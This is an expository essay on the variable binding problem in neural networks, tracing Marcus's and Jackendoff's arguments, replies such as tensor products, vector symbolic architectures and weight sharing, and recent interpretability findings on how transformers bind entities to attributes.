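# The variable binding problem as an argument against neural network generality

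## Marcus's argument that trained networks cannot extend rules to new cases

Variable binding is the assignment of a particular value to a slot, so that a single rule can apply to whatever the slot holds. In the function f(x) = x, the slot is x, and setting x to 7 binds 7 to it. Sentences also have slots. In "Mary chased John", Mary fills the role of chaser and John the role of the person chased. "John chased Mary" has the same words and roles but swaps the fillers. Mathematicians usually call slots and their contents variables and values, while linguists call them roles and fillers. A rule that treats every possible value of a variable alike, such as "copy x" or "add -ing to the verb stem", is an operation over variables. Such a rule also applies to new values, so an English speaker who hears the invented verb "blicket" can form "blicketing".

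Researchers have disputed whether neural networks can do this since the 1980s, because a network has no obvious slots. It consists of simple units, each with a level of activation, and connections between them, each with a numerical weight. Input units encode the stimulus. Activation then passes along the connections, multiplied by the weights, often through one or more layers of hidden units, to the output units. The weights usually start at random values. During training, a program compares the network's output for each example with the correct output and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Psychologists who model the mind with such networks are called connectionists.

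In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not explain a basic property of thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A mind that manipulates symbols has this ability automatically, since the same symbols can fill either role. They argued that a network either lacks the ability or has it because it implements a symbol system.

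The psychologist Gary Marcus turned this broad complaint into a narrower one that anyone with a computer could test. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) argues against the eliminative view that networks let psychologists drop symbols and rules from their theories altogether. Marcus hoped to encourage an implementational view instead, in which networks show how neurons could manipulate symbols. He made the argument most fully in *Relations between Variables* (2001), the third chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*.

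### The last digit

Suppose someone learns from four examples that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000. When Marcus asked people what goes with 1111, they said 1111. A standard network trained on strings that end in 0 generally produces 1110 instead, which fits the examples equally well because the last digit was 0 in all of them.

Marcus had earlier run a larger version with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy its input when he trained it on all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. But when he trained it only on the even numbers, whose last digit is 0, it still gave a final 0 for odd numbers. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

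The reason lies in the rule that adjusts the weights. For a connection from unit a to output unit j, backpropagation makes this change after each example:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of j × activation of a

error signal of j = (target of j − output of j) × output of j × (1 − output of j)

The change in each weight leaving an input unit is likewise multiplied by that unit's activation. The fourth input unit has activation 0 in all four training examples, so the change in each of its outgoing weights is always 0. Those weights stay at their random starting values however long training lasts, whatever the network learns about the first three digits. Marcus calls this input independence.

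The formula for output unit j contains the target and output of j and of no other output unit. This property, output independence, means that learning to copy the first digit does not change the weights that feed the fourth output. In training, the fourth output's target is always 0, so whenever that output is above 0, the error signal is negative and training pushes the output down. When the network is given 1111, the first three outputs copy their digits, but the fourth input sends its signal through weights that training never adjusted, and the fourth output stays near 0, so the network produces 1110.

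In a network with hidden layers, the outputs are not learned entirely independently, because all of them influence the hidden units they share. Marcus granted this, but answered that the connections from hidden units to outputs still have to be learned separately for each output. He called the two properties together training independence. They limit the network to its training space, the region of possible inputs made up of feature values that occurred in training. In this example, the even numbers lie inside that space and the odd numbers lie outside it.

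Marcus tested whether the network failed only because its fourth unit had effectively gone untrained. He added a switch to the input. With the switch off, he trained the network to invert all sixteen four-digit strings, turning 1110 into 0001, for example. With the switch on, the network had to copy the string, and he trained it only on strings ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, despite ample practice with the fourth digit in the inversion task. Generalization depends on the training space of the particular function. Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind would not help either, since a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and fail on the thousandth.

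Marcus tried that sentence pattern on the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, keeps a trace of its earlier internal state, and predicts the next word. Marcus's version had 13 input units, 13 output units, 40 hidden units, and 40 context units to hold the trace. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it was given "a blicket is a ...". People complete this with "blicket", but the network sometimes activated "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes activated no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights. Prior training on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not fix this.

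The same network did generalize in other ways, but one of Marcus's simulations shows that it did so differently from a person. He trained it on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets ...". The network activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70, a sensible guess. He then trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, and it predicted "Mary" less and less strongly. A person who hears that John blickets Susan has no reason to think "John blickets Mary" any less grammatical. The units for the two names had behaved alike only because they had been trained alike, not because the network had learned that any name can fill the slot.

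### What the argument covers

Marcus argued that whether a neural network represents rules depends on how it encodes variables. He explicitly rejected both the claim that networks cannot represent rules and the claim that they always contain hidden ones.

Copying is easy if a single unit represents the whole variable and its activation represents the value. A single connection of weight 1.0 from an input unit to an output unit then computes f(x) = x for every number, and a weight of 2.0 computes f(x) = 2x, provided the output unit passes its input on unchanged. Training can only choose among such rules, so a few examples are enough. For the same reason, a network like this could never learn a telephone directory, where the numbers follow no rule.

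If a network represents a variable with many units, such as four units for four binary digits, it can still represent copying. It needs only a connection from each input digit to the matching output digit. But it can also represent many other mappings, and backpropagation does not favor the one that treats all the digits alike. Marcus's critique is therefore about learning. It applies to networks that spread a variable over many units and train by backpropagation or another method that adjusts each weight from local information. Many of the models that psychologists were publishing at the time were of this kind.

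Marcus chose copying as a test because it is a one-to-one rule that holds for everything in its domain. Each new input calls for its own output, so a network can't succeed by assigning the input to a category it has already learned. He did not think the network's answer was irrational, since the final digit is never 1 in the training data and 1110 extends that pattern correctly. For tasks in which people generalize narrowly, he thought local learning might be the better model. He cited an experiment in which people adapted to false feedback about where they were pointing, but mostly near the spots where they had received it.

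What would an adequate system need? Marcus listed five things:

1. a way to distinguish variables from their instances;
2. a way to represent abstract relationships between variables, such as y = x + 2;
3. a way to bind a particular instance to a variable;
4. a way to apply operations, such as copying, to arbitrary instances;
5. a way to extract relationships between variables from training examples.

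The one-unit-per-variable network meets all five criteria, so the list isn't an argument against networks in general. But this kind of network is limited in scope. Nobody could explain how it would join a verb to its suffix, or one part of a sentence to another, so Marcus looked to richer schemes, especially memory registers like those of a computer.

### The infants

Marcus's argument matters to psychology only if people do generalize beyond their training space. For the digit strings, the evidence came from informally asking people. The main experimental evidence came from a study of seven-month-old infants that Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. Sixteen infants heard about two minutes of synthesized three-syllable "sentences". Some heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". At test, every syllable was new ("wo fe wo",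 "wo fe fe"), and the experimenters timed how long each infant looked towards a flashing light while a sentence played from a speaker behind it. Fifteen of the sixteen looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, and the average looking time was 9.0 seconds for unfamiliar patterns and 6.3 seconds for familiar ones.

A second experiment used syllables chosen so that a learner could not succeed by tracking sound features such as voicing. Again, fifteen of sixteen infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (7.35 seconds versus 5.6 seconds). A third experiment compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, and all sixteen infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (8.5 seconds versus 6.4 seconds). Elman's network could not match these results because new syllables meant untrained units or untrained feature values.

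Marcus counted at least nine connectionist models of the infant data in less than a year. He found that the ones that worked contained an operation that applies to every instance of a variable, whatever their makers called them. Thomas Shultz's model used one unit for each position in the sentence. Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained theirs with an external teacher that itself checked whether two syllables were the same. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes's network came closest to an exception. It learned new sentences faster when they fitted the old pattern, but it also relied on which syllable came last. In a follow-up comparison, it predicted that infants would look longer at "fe wo fe" than at "fe wo wo", but they looked longer at "fe wo wo".

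Two later multi-laboratory studies failed to replicate the infant result. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original sounds and procedure, and found no difference in looking time. Levelt, a co-author, suggested in a report by Medical Xpress (2022) that the original syllables were too English for infants elsewhere, and said that a larger study would use sounds common to many languages. In that study, *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories. They found strong statistical evidence that there was no effect, and neither age nor the choice of procedure made a difference. Visser and colleagues note that dozens of earlier studies had replicated and extended the 1999 finding,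 but a null result on this scale should weigh more than many small positive ones.

This removes the best evidence that the ability appears in the first year of life, and with it much of the support for calling it innate. It weakens the case against the networks less, because adults can still extend rules to new cases. They can say that a blicket is a blicket and, in another of Marcus's examples, turn S O C into C O S given that W X H becomes H X W. But adults have had decades of experience, and a critic may fairly ask how much of the ability came from it.

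### Distributed codes

When Marcus first described training independence, a common response was that the problem came from his input codes. If each word has its own unit, a new word is always unfamiliar to the network. If words were instead patterns over shared features, such as sounds or aspects of meaning, a new word would be a new combination of familiar features. Elman made this argument in 1998.

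Marcus had two answers. The first was that new items often contain untrained features as well as new combinations, so the same problem arises for the features. The second was the superposition catastrophe, which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg had identified in 1981. Suppose four items have the codes a = 1010, b = 1100, c = 0011 and d = 0101. Showing a and d together produces 1111, but so does showing b and c together, so the units don't indicate which pair is meant. Elman's network runs into this because its task is to activate every word that might come next. After "cats chase" it should activate "mice", "dogs" and other nouns but no verbs, and with overlapping codes the sum of the nouns looks much like the sum of the verbs. Elman had tried random ten-digit codes in an unpublished 1988 report. According to *Relations between Variables*, the network was still making many mistakes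 after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

The second objection is strong against that model but doesn't apply to every use of distributed codes. The catastrophe arises when one set of units has to represent several items at once. Copying a digit string or finishing "a blicket is a ..." requires a single answer, so only the first objection applies. Its strength depends on how many of the new item's features appeared in training, which varies with the code and the data.

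### The identity theorem

Marcus reasoned from the equations of backpropagation and from simulations. Mathematicians later gave more general arguments for his conclusion. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) gave the first, and *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) extended it to standard training methods. Their example is a language of two-letter words in which AA, GG, LL and MM are good and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. People say that YY is good and YZ is not.

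Let D be the training data and L(D, w) the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z wherever either is the second letter of a word, and otherwise changes nothing. No training word contains Y or Z, so applying τ to the data leaves it as it was: τ(D) = D. Now suppose that the learner is indifferent to the swap, in the sense that applying τ to both the training data and the test word never changes the rating: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Then

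L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

With w = YY, this means that YZ gets the same rating as YY. The learner can't have acquired the rule.

The proof takes one line, but it is harder to show which learners are unaffected by the swap. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove this for networks that give each letter its own unit and train by ordinary gradient descent from suitably random weights. For such a network, the swap only relabels two input units that played no part in training. A single network may score YY or YZ higher because of its random starting weights, but on average the scores are equal. Adding layers doesn't change this, and a version of the result covers recurrent networks.

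Distributed codes can enable a network to distinguish identical pairs such as YY from mismatched pairs such as YZ, but experiments with them have had mixed results. Tupper and Shahriari gave each letter a random 26-digit code and found that their networks rated YY and ZZ fairly high, but rated YZ and ZY just as high. Brugiapaglia and colleagues used codes with exactly three active digits and a different training method, and their networks did rate YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY on average, though far from perfectly. These results partly support Elman's reply, but they don't show that distributed codes are the general remedy he seemed to suggest.

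The theorem also requires that the swap leave the training data unchanged. Once Y and Z appear as second letters in different ways, τ(D) no longer equals D and the proof doesn't apply. The theorem thus confirms Marcus's claim about wholly new items but doesn't cover his stronger claim, that a network will not extend a rule to a familiar item that is new to that rule. The support for that claim is still his own analysis and simulations of 1990s networks.

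### Sharing weights

Another possible solution is to share weights instead of training them independently. Convolutional networks, developed for image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a network that learns a feature in one corner can recognize it in another. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) tried this approach on both of Marcus's challenges in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They accept that training independence limits standard networks but argue that a network need not have it.

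For the copying task, the networks were trained on the sixteen even numbers of five binary digits and tested on the sixteen odd ones. A network with separate weights for each digit position got 12% of the test items right. The same network got 100% when its weights were shared across positions, because any change that training made to the weights at the first four positions also applied to the fifth.

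The syllable patterns needed another kind of weight sharing. Mitchell and Bowers gave each of twelve syllables three input units, one for each place in the sequence. "Wo fe wo" sets the units for "wo" to 101 and those for "fe" to 010. The network applies the same weights to every syllable's units, so a detector for 101 signals ABA whichever syllable triggers it. On syllables absent from training, this network scored 100%, while the version without sharing scored 45%, which is about chance.

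It is unclear whether the convolutional copier refutes Marcus's argument or illustrates it. In 1998, a critic made a similar proposal, to solve the copying task with a single input unit and a single output unit that move along the string one digit at a time. Marcus replied that such a device carries out the instruction "repeat for each bit: copy it", and so implements a symbolic algorithm. The convolutional copier does much the same at all positions at once. Mitchell and Bowers describe algebraic rules and weight sharing as two ways of meeting the requirement that behaviour stay the same when one item replaces another. They still distinguish the two mechanisms, because a rule with a variable exists once and is not tied to any particular word, while their network has a copy of the detector for every word.

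Marcus's test for an implementation was whether the network's predictions and intermediate states map systematically onto those of a reasonable symbolic model. The copier seems to meet this test, but it is debatable whether the syllable network does. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that backpropagation in an unconstrained network will not find these rules and that the network needs some prior structure to learn them. In these experiments, the researchers supplied that structure. They worked out beforehand which kind of sameness each task required, then shared weights across positions for one task and across words for the other.

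## Jackendoff's four challenges and the neural designs offered in reply

Understanding a sentence requires a network to bind many values to variables at once, whereas copying a digit string requires only one binding. In *Foundations of Language* (2002), the linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that neuroscientists had not recognized how hard it is to make many bindings at once. Drawing heavily on Marcus, he set four challenges for anyone explaining how neurons handle language.

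### The four challenges

Jackendoff called the first challenge the massiveness of the binding problem. Vision scientists usually illustrate binding with something like a red square beside a blue circle, where the brain has to keep each color with its shape. Jackendoff's example was the sentence "The little star's beside a big star", for which he diagrammed the sounds, syntax, meaning and spatial layout. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2003), counted roughly 130 items in the diagram and 160 relations between them. A listener assembles all this in the time it takes to hear the sentence.

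Most sentences are also new to the listener, so the brain can't keep a dedicated neuron for each one. Van der Velde and de Kamps write in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* (2006) that an average English speaker of 17 knows more than 60,000 words, enough for some 10^20 sentences of up to 20 words. Someone who has just learned that Dumbledore is headmaster of Hogwarts immediately understands "Dumbledore chases the mouse".

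The "problem of 2" comes from the repeated word in Jackendoff's sentence. If hearing "star" activates a certain group of neurons, hearing it again only reactivates the same group. Nothing records that there are two stars, one little and one big, rather than a single star that is both. The brain might hold several copies of each word, but van der Velde and de Kamps object that this would split up what a person knows. If one copy of "cat" takes part in "cat chases mouse" and another in "dog bites cat", the two facts are about different kinds of animals.

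The problem of variables is closest to Marcus's own argument. Anyone who hears that John gave Mary a book can infer that Mary owns a book. Give(x, y, z) implies own(y, z) for any giver, recipient and gift, so the rule also works when Dumbledore gives Harry a broom. Variables in grammar usually have types as well, so a slot may accept any noun phrase but no verb.

The last challenge concerns memory. Neuroscientists generally think that working memory, which holds information for a short time, depends on neurons that keep firing, while long-term memory depends on changes in the connections between neurons. Yet the same sentence structure can be stored in either, and can pass from one to the other after a single hearing. Jackendoff's 2007 article *Linguistics in cognitive science* gives the example "I'll meet you for lunch at noon". A person can hear this once and show up, whereas a standard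 network needs thousands of small weight changes to store anything.

Jackendoff concluded that typical connectionist models failed these challenges. He expected little productive discussion between linguists and neuroscientists until somebody met them with a technical innovation. In August 2002 the computer scientist Jerome Feldman posted the challenges to a mailing list for connectionist researchers. According to Gayler, he received few responses, and none convinced him that a standard technique would work. Several non-standard techniques existed, however, and some were more than a decade old.

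### Tensor products

The most obvious way to bind a filler to a role is to give each pair its own unit. One unit is active when John is the agent (the one who acts), another when Mary is the agent, and another when John is the patient (the one acted upon). Marcus calls this conjunctive coding. It needs a unit for every combination, and it has none for a name that is new to the network. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) offered a more general scheme, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each filler and each role is a vector, a list of numbers that gives the activation of each unit in a group. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a grid of numbers. It then adds the grids for all the pairs together to represent the whole structure.

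One example is "John chased Mary", with the codes John = (1, 1, 0), agent = (0, 1, 1), Mary = (0, 1, 1) and patient = (1, 0, 0). In each grid below, the rows correspond to the numbers in the filler and the columns to the numbers in the role.

```
John as agent      Mary as patient      Sum
   0 1 1               0 0 0            0 1 1
   0 1 1       +       1 0 0       =    1 1 1
   0 0 0               1 0 0            1 0 0
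```

The first step in finding the agent is to multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, and add up the results. The first row gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, the second also gives 2, and the third gives 0. The squared length of the agent vector is 0² + 1² + 1² = 2, and dividing (2, 2, 0) by 2 gives (1, 1, 0), which is John. The same steps with the patient vector, whose squared length is 1, give (0, 1, 1), which is Mary. Mary and agent have the same code, but this causes no confusion because one is a pattern over filler units and the other over role units.

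Swapping the two people produces a different grid. If the network had only added the codes for John and Mary, it would have got (1, 2, 1) no matter who did the chasing, which is the superposition catastrophe again. Multiplying each person's code by their role before adding avoids this.

Recovery is exact here because the role vectors are orthogonal: multiplying them number by number and adding up gives 0×1 + 1×0 + 1×0 = 0. Write f for fillers, r for roles and a dot for this multiply-and-add operation. Probing the sum with role i then gives

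fᵢ (rᵢ · rᵢ) + the sum, over every other role j, of fⱼ (rⱼ · rᵢ).

Dividing by rᵢ · rᵢ, the squared length, leaves the right filler plus a share of each wrong one. When the roles are orthogonal, all those shares are zero. If the code for patient were instead (1, 1, 0), it would overlap with the code for agent, and a query for the agent would return John plus half of Mary, or (1, 1.5, 0.5). Smolensky calls this intrusion. He also proved that a network can avoid it whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The network must then probe with a specially computed vector instead of the role itself. In this example (0, 0, 1) works, because its dot product is 1 with agent and 0 with patient.

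A tensor product needs far fewer units than conjunctive coding. For 128 fillers and 4 roles, *Relations between Variables* gives 512 units for conjunctive coding and 23 for a tensor product (7 for the filler, 2 for the role and 14 for their products). The second figure is a little low, because recovering all four fillers exactly from one sum requires linearly independent roles, which take at least four units. With four role units, the total is 39.

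Tensor products handle a new filler as easily as an old one, and they can bind the same filler to two roles at once. They cope less well with the massiveness of binding, because sentences contain phrases inside phrases. A grid can serve as the filler of a further role, but every level multiplies the size. With ten units per vector, one binding takes 100 units, a binding inside a binding takes 1,000, and the next level takes 10,000. Gayler considered this growth thoroughly impractical, and Marcus also doubted that the brain represents nested structures this way. The grid also does not explain memory by itself, because the binding lasts only while the units stay active.

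### Vector symbolic architectures

In the 1990s Tony Plate, Pentti Kanerva and others found ways to bind two vectors by compressing the grid of their products back to the length of the original vectors. Gayler named this family vector symbolic architectures. In his version, binding keeps only the products on the grid's diagonal, which are the first number of one vector times the first of the other, the second times the second, and so on. If every number is 1 or −1, multiplying by either vector again undoes the binding and returns the other. Let agent be (1, −1, 1, −1) and John be (1, 1, −1, −1). Their product is (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying that by agent returns (1, 1, −1, −1), which is John.

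With this kind of multiplication, written \*, "John chased Mary" becomes agent\*John + patient\*Mary. Multiplying by agent gives John + agent\*patient\*Mary, where the second term is noise that would vanish with orthogonal roles in a tensor product. If the vectors are long and random, this term resembles no word the system has stored, so the system can compare the whole result with its vocabulary and pick the closest match. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes a version of the programming language Lisp made of such vectors. Its definition allows for the noise by requiring only an approximate inverse, whose result correlates with the vector sought.

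Long vectors keep the noise manageable. With random vectors of 10,000 numbers, the right word scores about 10,000. If the sum contains 160 unrelated bindings, the number of relations in Jackendoff's diagram, noise typically shifts a score by about 1,260. The right word would still stand out, although the parts of a real sentence are less independent than this calculation assumes.

Gayler answered the challenges one by one. On massiveness, he pointed out that a layer of units can bind two vectors in a single pass without training, even if the vectors are new. The resulting vector has the same length as the two it binds, so it can become part of a larger structure. But he conceded that no existing system could determine from the incoming words which structure to build.

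The problem of 2 took him more work. Adding "star" to itself gives only a stronger "star". Binding each star to its size distinguishes a little star from a big one, because little\*star and big\*star are quite different vectors. But this fails for a little star and a red star, because little\*star + red\*star equals (little + red)\*star, which could also describe one little red star. He therefore gave each object a tag, made by shuffling the numbers in the object's description in a fixed way, and bound the tag to the description. This keeps each star's properties together. Two objects with identical descriptions still get identical vectors, which he thought reasonable.

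For variables, Gayler offered both ordinary binding and a substitution operation that is closer to a rule. To replace x with b in the structure x\*y, the system multiplies the structure by x\*b. The two x's cancel, leaving b\*y. This works for any b, and x can be any part of a structure.

On memory, he argued that Jackendoff had misidentified the difficulty. In a standard network, a thought is a vector of activations, but long-term knowledge is a matrix of connection weights, so the two have different forms. In a vector symbolic architecture, both are vectors of the same length, and the network stores a new fact in one step by adding its vector to those already there. This shows that the two kinds of memory could share a code. He only listed candidates for how neurons would make the addition persist, such as a lasting strengthening of connections.

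### Synchrony, blackboards and registers

Temporal synchrony records a binding in the timing of activation, whereas tensor products and their descendants record it in the pattern of activation. Units for fillers and roles switch on and off rhythmically, and a filler is bound to whichever role fires in step with it. For "Sam sold a book", the units for Sam and the seller fire together, and the units for the book and the thing sold fire together at another point in the cycle.

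Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde used this to build a model that applies the rule about giving and owning. When the model is queried on whether Mary owns a book, "Mary" fires in step with "owner" and "book" in step with "thing owned". Fixed connections pass this timing from "owner" to "recipient" and from "thing owned" to "thing given", so "Mary" now fires in step with "recipient" and "book" with "thing given". A unit that stores the fact that John gave Mary a book detects the match and outputs yes. The model answers the problem of variables because its connections link roles to roles, so the same wiring works for any filler.

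Synchronous firing does less well on the other challenges. Marcus objected that a brain could probably distinguish fewer than ten phases of the cycle. Some modelers counted this limit in the theory's favor, since people also struggle to keep track of many items in rapid reasoning. But ten phases are too few for the 130 items in Jackendoff's diagram, let alone the millions of facts about who did what to whom that a person remembers for years. The simplest version also fails on the problem of 2. Van der Velde and de Kamps consider "John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a pen". The neurons for John have to fire in step with those for both "giver" and "recipient", and so do the neurons for Mary. This produces the same pattern as "John gives Mary a pen and Mary gives John a book".

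Their own design, the neural blackboard, has one group of neurons for each word, plus structure assemblies, which are groups of neurons that stand for grammatical positions such as a noun phrase or a verb phrase. When someone hears "The cat chases the mouse", the neurons for "cat" connect temporarily to one noun assembly and those for "mouse" to another. These assemblies connect to the agent and patient slots of a verb assembly, which is itself connected to "chases". The pathways already exist, and sustained activity in small gating circuits opens the ones needed for the sentence. "Star" can therefore connect to two noun assemblies, one linked to "little" and the other to "big", without being copied.

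Van der Velde and de Kamps argue that the architecture meets all four challenges. They especially value its use of only one representation for each word. A computer easily solves the problem of 2 by writing the code for "star" twice, but only because the code is arbitrary and has no links to what the system has seen or knows about stars. Neurons that have such links are hard to duplicate.

Marcus nevertheless preferred registers, which are close to the computer's solution. A register is a memory element that has two or more stable states and stays in whichever it was last put. *Relations between Variables* shows that a single unit can act as a register if it has a connection of the right strength back to itself. The unit goes to 0 when its input is 0 and to 1 when its input is 1. An input of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and it keeps its value after the input stops. A set of such units can hold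 the code for any filler, and a second set can hold the same code again, so the problem of 2 doesn't arise. Registers also suit memories that form at once. Marcus borrows an example from Jackendoff and Maja Mataric in which a driver who usually parks in lot L parks once in lot E and remembers to go to E at the end of the day.

He conjectured that the brain's registers were cells or circuits, or that they lay inside cells, where gene activity might store a value. Smolensky had already argued that registers were neither natural nor desirable in a connectionist model. Registers confine each variable to its own region of the network, and a system with n registers can hold n values precisely but no more. Tensor products instead degrade gradually as they fill up. Registers are a special case of tensor products in which each role has a single unit of its own, so the grid becomes a row of separate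 stores.

### What the designs leave to the designer

Marcus had a reservation about all these schemes, including his own, because representing a binding is different from using it. The grid for "John chased Mary" records who did what, but nothing in it turns the sentence into "Mary was chased by John". A computer needs instructions such as "copy" and "compare" as well as registers, and Marcus suspected that the brain has similar instructions. Designers could meet part of this objection, since Shastri and Ajjanagadde's wiring draws inferences and Gayler's substitution replaces one component with another.

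The objection that people built these abilities in is harder to answer. Marcus's last requirement for an adequate system was a way to extract relationships between variables from examples, and none of these binding schemes provides that by itself. Gayler acknowledged this, and thought vector symbolic architectures were little known partly because good performance depends on good design, with no training procedure to make up for a poor one. Smolensky warned that "an excessively generous representation may essentially solve the problem in advance". He studied representation first because he doubted that the learning methods of 1990 could discover representations of linguistic structure. Even if they someday did, he added, researchers would still have to explain how the trained network represented a sentence.

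Other connectionists thought that trained networks could already do more than Jackendoff realized. McClelland and Bybee gave examples in *Gradience of Gradience*, a reply to his 2007 article. One model, the Sentence Gestalt, updates a single pattern of activation after each word and can then answer questions about who filled which role, though the pattern has no visible slots. A related model processes short stories, such as one in which Mark greets John at a restaurant, and keeps track of which man is the customer. To explain how memories can form in one hearing, they cited a theory that pairs a slow-learning network, like the brain's cortex, with a fast-learning one, like the hippocampus. They did not claim that networks could fully handle complex sentences.

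McClelland and Bybee also questioned the premise of the challenges. Jackendoff defined a productive pattern as one governed by a rule with a variable, while they defined it as a pattern that people tend to extend to new forms, which allows for degrees. People are more willing to add "-ed" to some invented verbs than to others, depending on the verbs' sound and meaning. Marcus's algebraic rules treat all values of a variable alike, so a rule whose strength varies with the filler is not algebraic in his sense. This variation is good evidence against a purely algebraic account of the past tense, but it has less force for inferring ownership from giving, where the identity of the people makes no difference.

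McClelland and Bybee's most direct answer to Marcus was a simulation. The network received a string of binary digits, plus one extra digit that indicated whether to copy or invert the string. It learned from randomly chosen examples, and about 1,000 were enough for every length they tried, from 1 digit to 30. At 30 digits, that is less than one in two million of the possible cases, so the network can't have memorized them all. They concluded that it had learned a very general relationship.

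But random examples show every digit as both 0 and 1 under both instructions, so the test strings all lie inside the training space. The constant number of examples is also what one would expect if each output unit learned its own digit separately, since every example trains all the units at once. Marcus's own copy-or-invert network, by contrast, had failed on a string outside its training space for copying.

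## How transformers bind values to variables, and where they fail

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers learn by backpropagation and aren't built with a register for each variable or an explicit binding operation. They still learn to link values to variables, and researchers have worked out much of how they do it.

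### Attention

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers updates these vectors. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. The final vector at the last position determines the prediction of the next token.

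Consider "Box A holds an apple, box B holds a banana. What is in box B?" Suppose a head in an early layer has copied each box's letter to the fruit after it, so that the vector at "banana" also encodes B. A later head can then fetch the answer. It multiplies the vectors by matrices of learned weights to compute queries, keys and values. The query at the end of the question encodes the box in question, the key at each fruit encodes its box, and the value encodes the fruit itself. With invented numbers, these might be:

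```
                  Key       Value
apple (box A)     (4, 0)    (1, 0)
banana (box B)    (0, 4)    (0, 1)

Query for box B:  (0, 1)
```

The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives scores of 0 for "apple" and 4 for "banana". Real heads also scale the scores down before the next step. The head then raises e to the power of each score, which gives 1 and about 54.6, and divides both by their total to get weights of 0.02 and 0.98. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.02 × (1, 0) + 0.98 × (0, 1) = (0.02, 0.98), which is almost exactly the value for "banana". A question about box A would have the query (1, 0) and produce "apple".

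Here the key depends only on the box and the value only on the fruit. If box B holds a hammer instead, the same head copies "hammer". The head uses the same matrices at every position, so what it learns about copying from one position applies to the others. The same kind of weight sharing let Mitchell and Bowers's network copy a digit it had only ever seen as 0. The connections between positions were fixed in that network, whereas attention sets them anew for each text. Attention also helps with Jackendoff's problem of 2, because two occurrences of "star" have separate positions, so one can take in information from "little" and the other from "big".

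### Binding signals in trained models

Researchers use causal interventions to test whether trained models work this way. They typically run a model on two texts, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models, mainly Meta's LLaMA 30B, handle texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives each pair its own binding ID, made up of two vectors, and adds one to the person's vector and the other to the country's. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with Bob's ID.

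They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the IDs of the two countries. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00, as expected if each person is now bound to the other's country. Swapping the people's IDs as well brought accuracy back to 0.97. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. The IDs work by addition, which led to the superposition catastrophe in older networks, but here each sum stays at its own position, so the sums don't merge.

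That test involved only two people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, with nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 2 to 72 billion parameters (learned weights). In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They copied activity from the end of a second text, in which Ann is in second place and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model could now give any of three wrong answers, depending on what the copied activity encoded:

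- "jam", if it encoded a position, since Joe and jam are second in the original list;
- "ale", if it encoded the name Ann, since Ann loves ale in the original;
- "pie", if it encoded a pointer to the answer itself.

The models used all three signals, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call positional, lexical and reflexive. Position worked well at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behavior, and many of the other answers came from neighboring groups. Ordinary computer memory doesn't mix up neighboring addresses in this way. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining the three signals matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess.

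Sentences often give several facts about each person, so a single index isn't enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, examined texts that state facts such as where Sean and Jose were each born and now live. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found a grid-like code, with one direction for the person's place in the order and another for the relation's. Jose's current home occupies the cell for the second person and second relation. When they moved the activity for "Berlin" across the grid, the model favored "Berlin" most strongly when the activity was in its original cell. Disturbing the activity along these two directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect.

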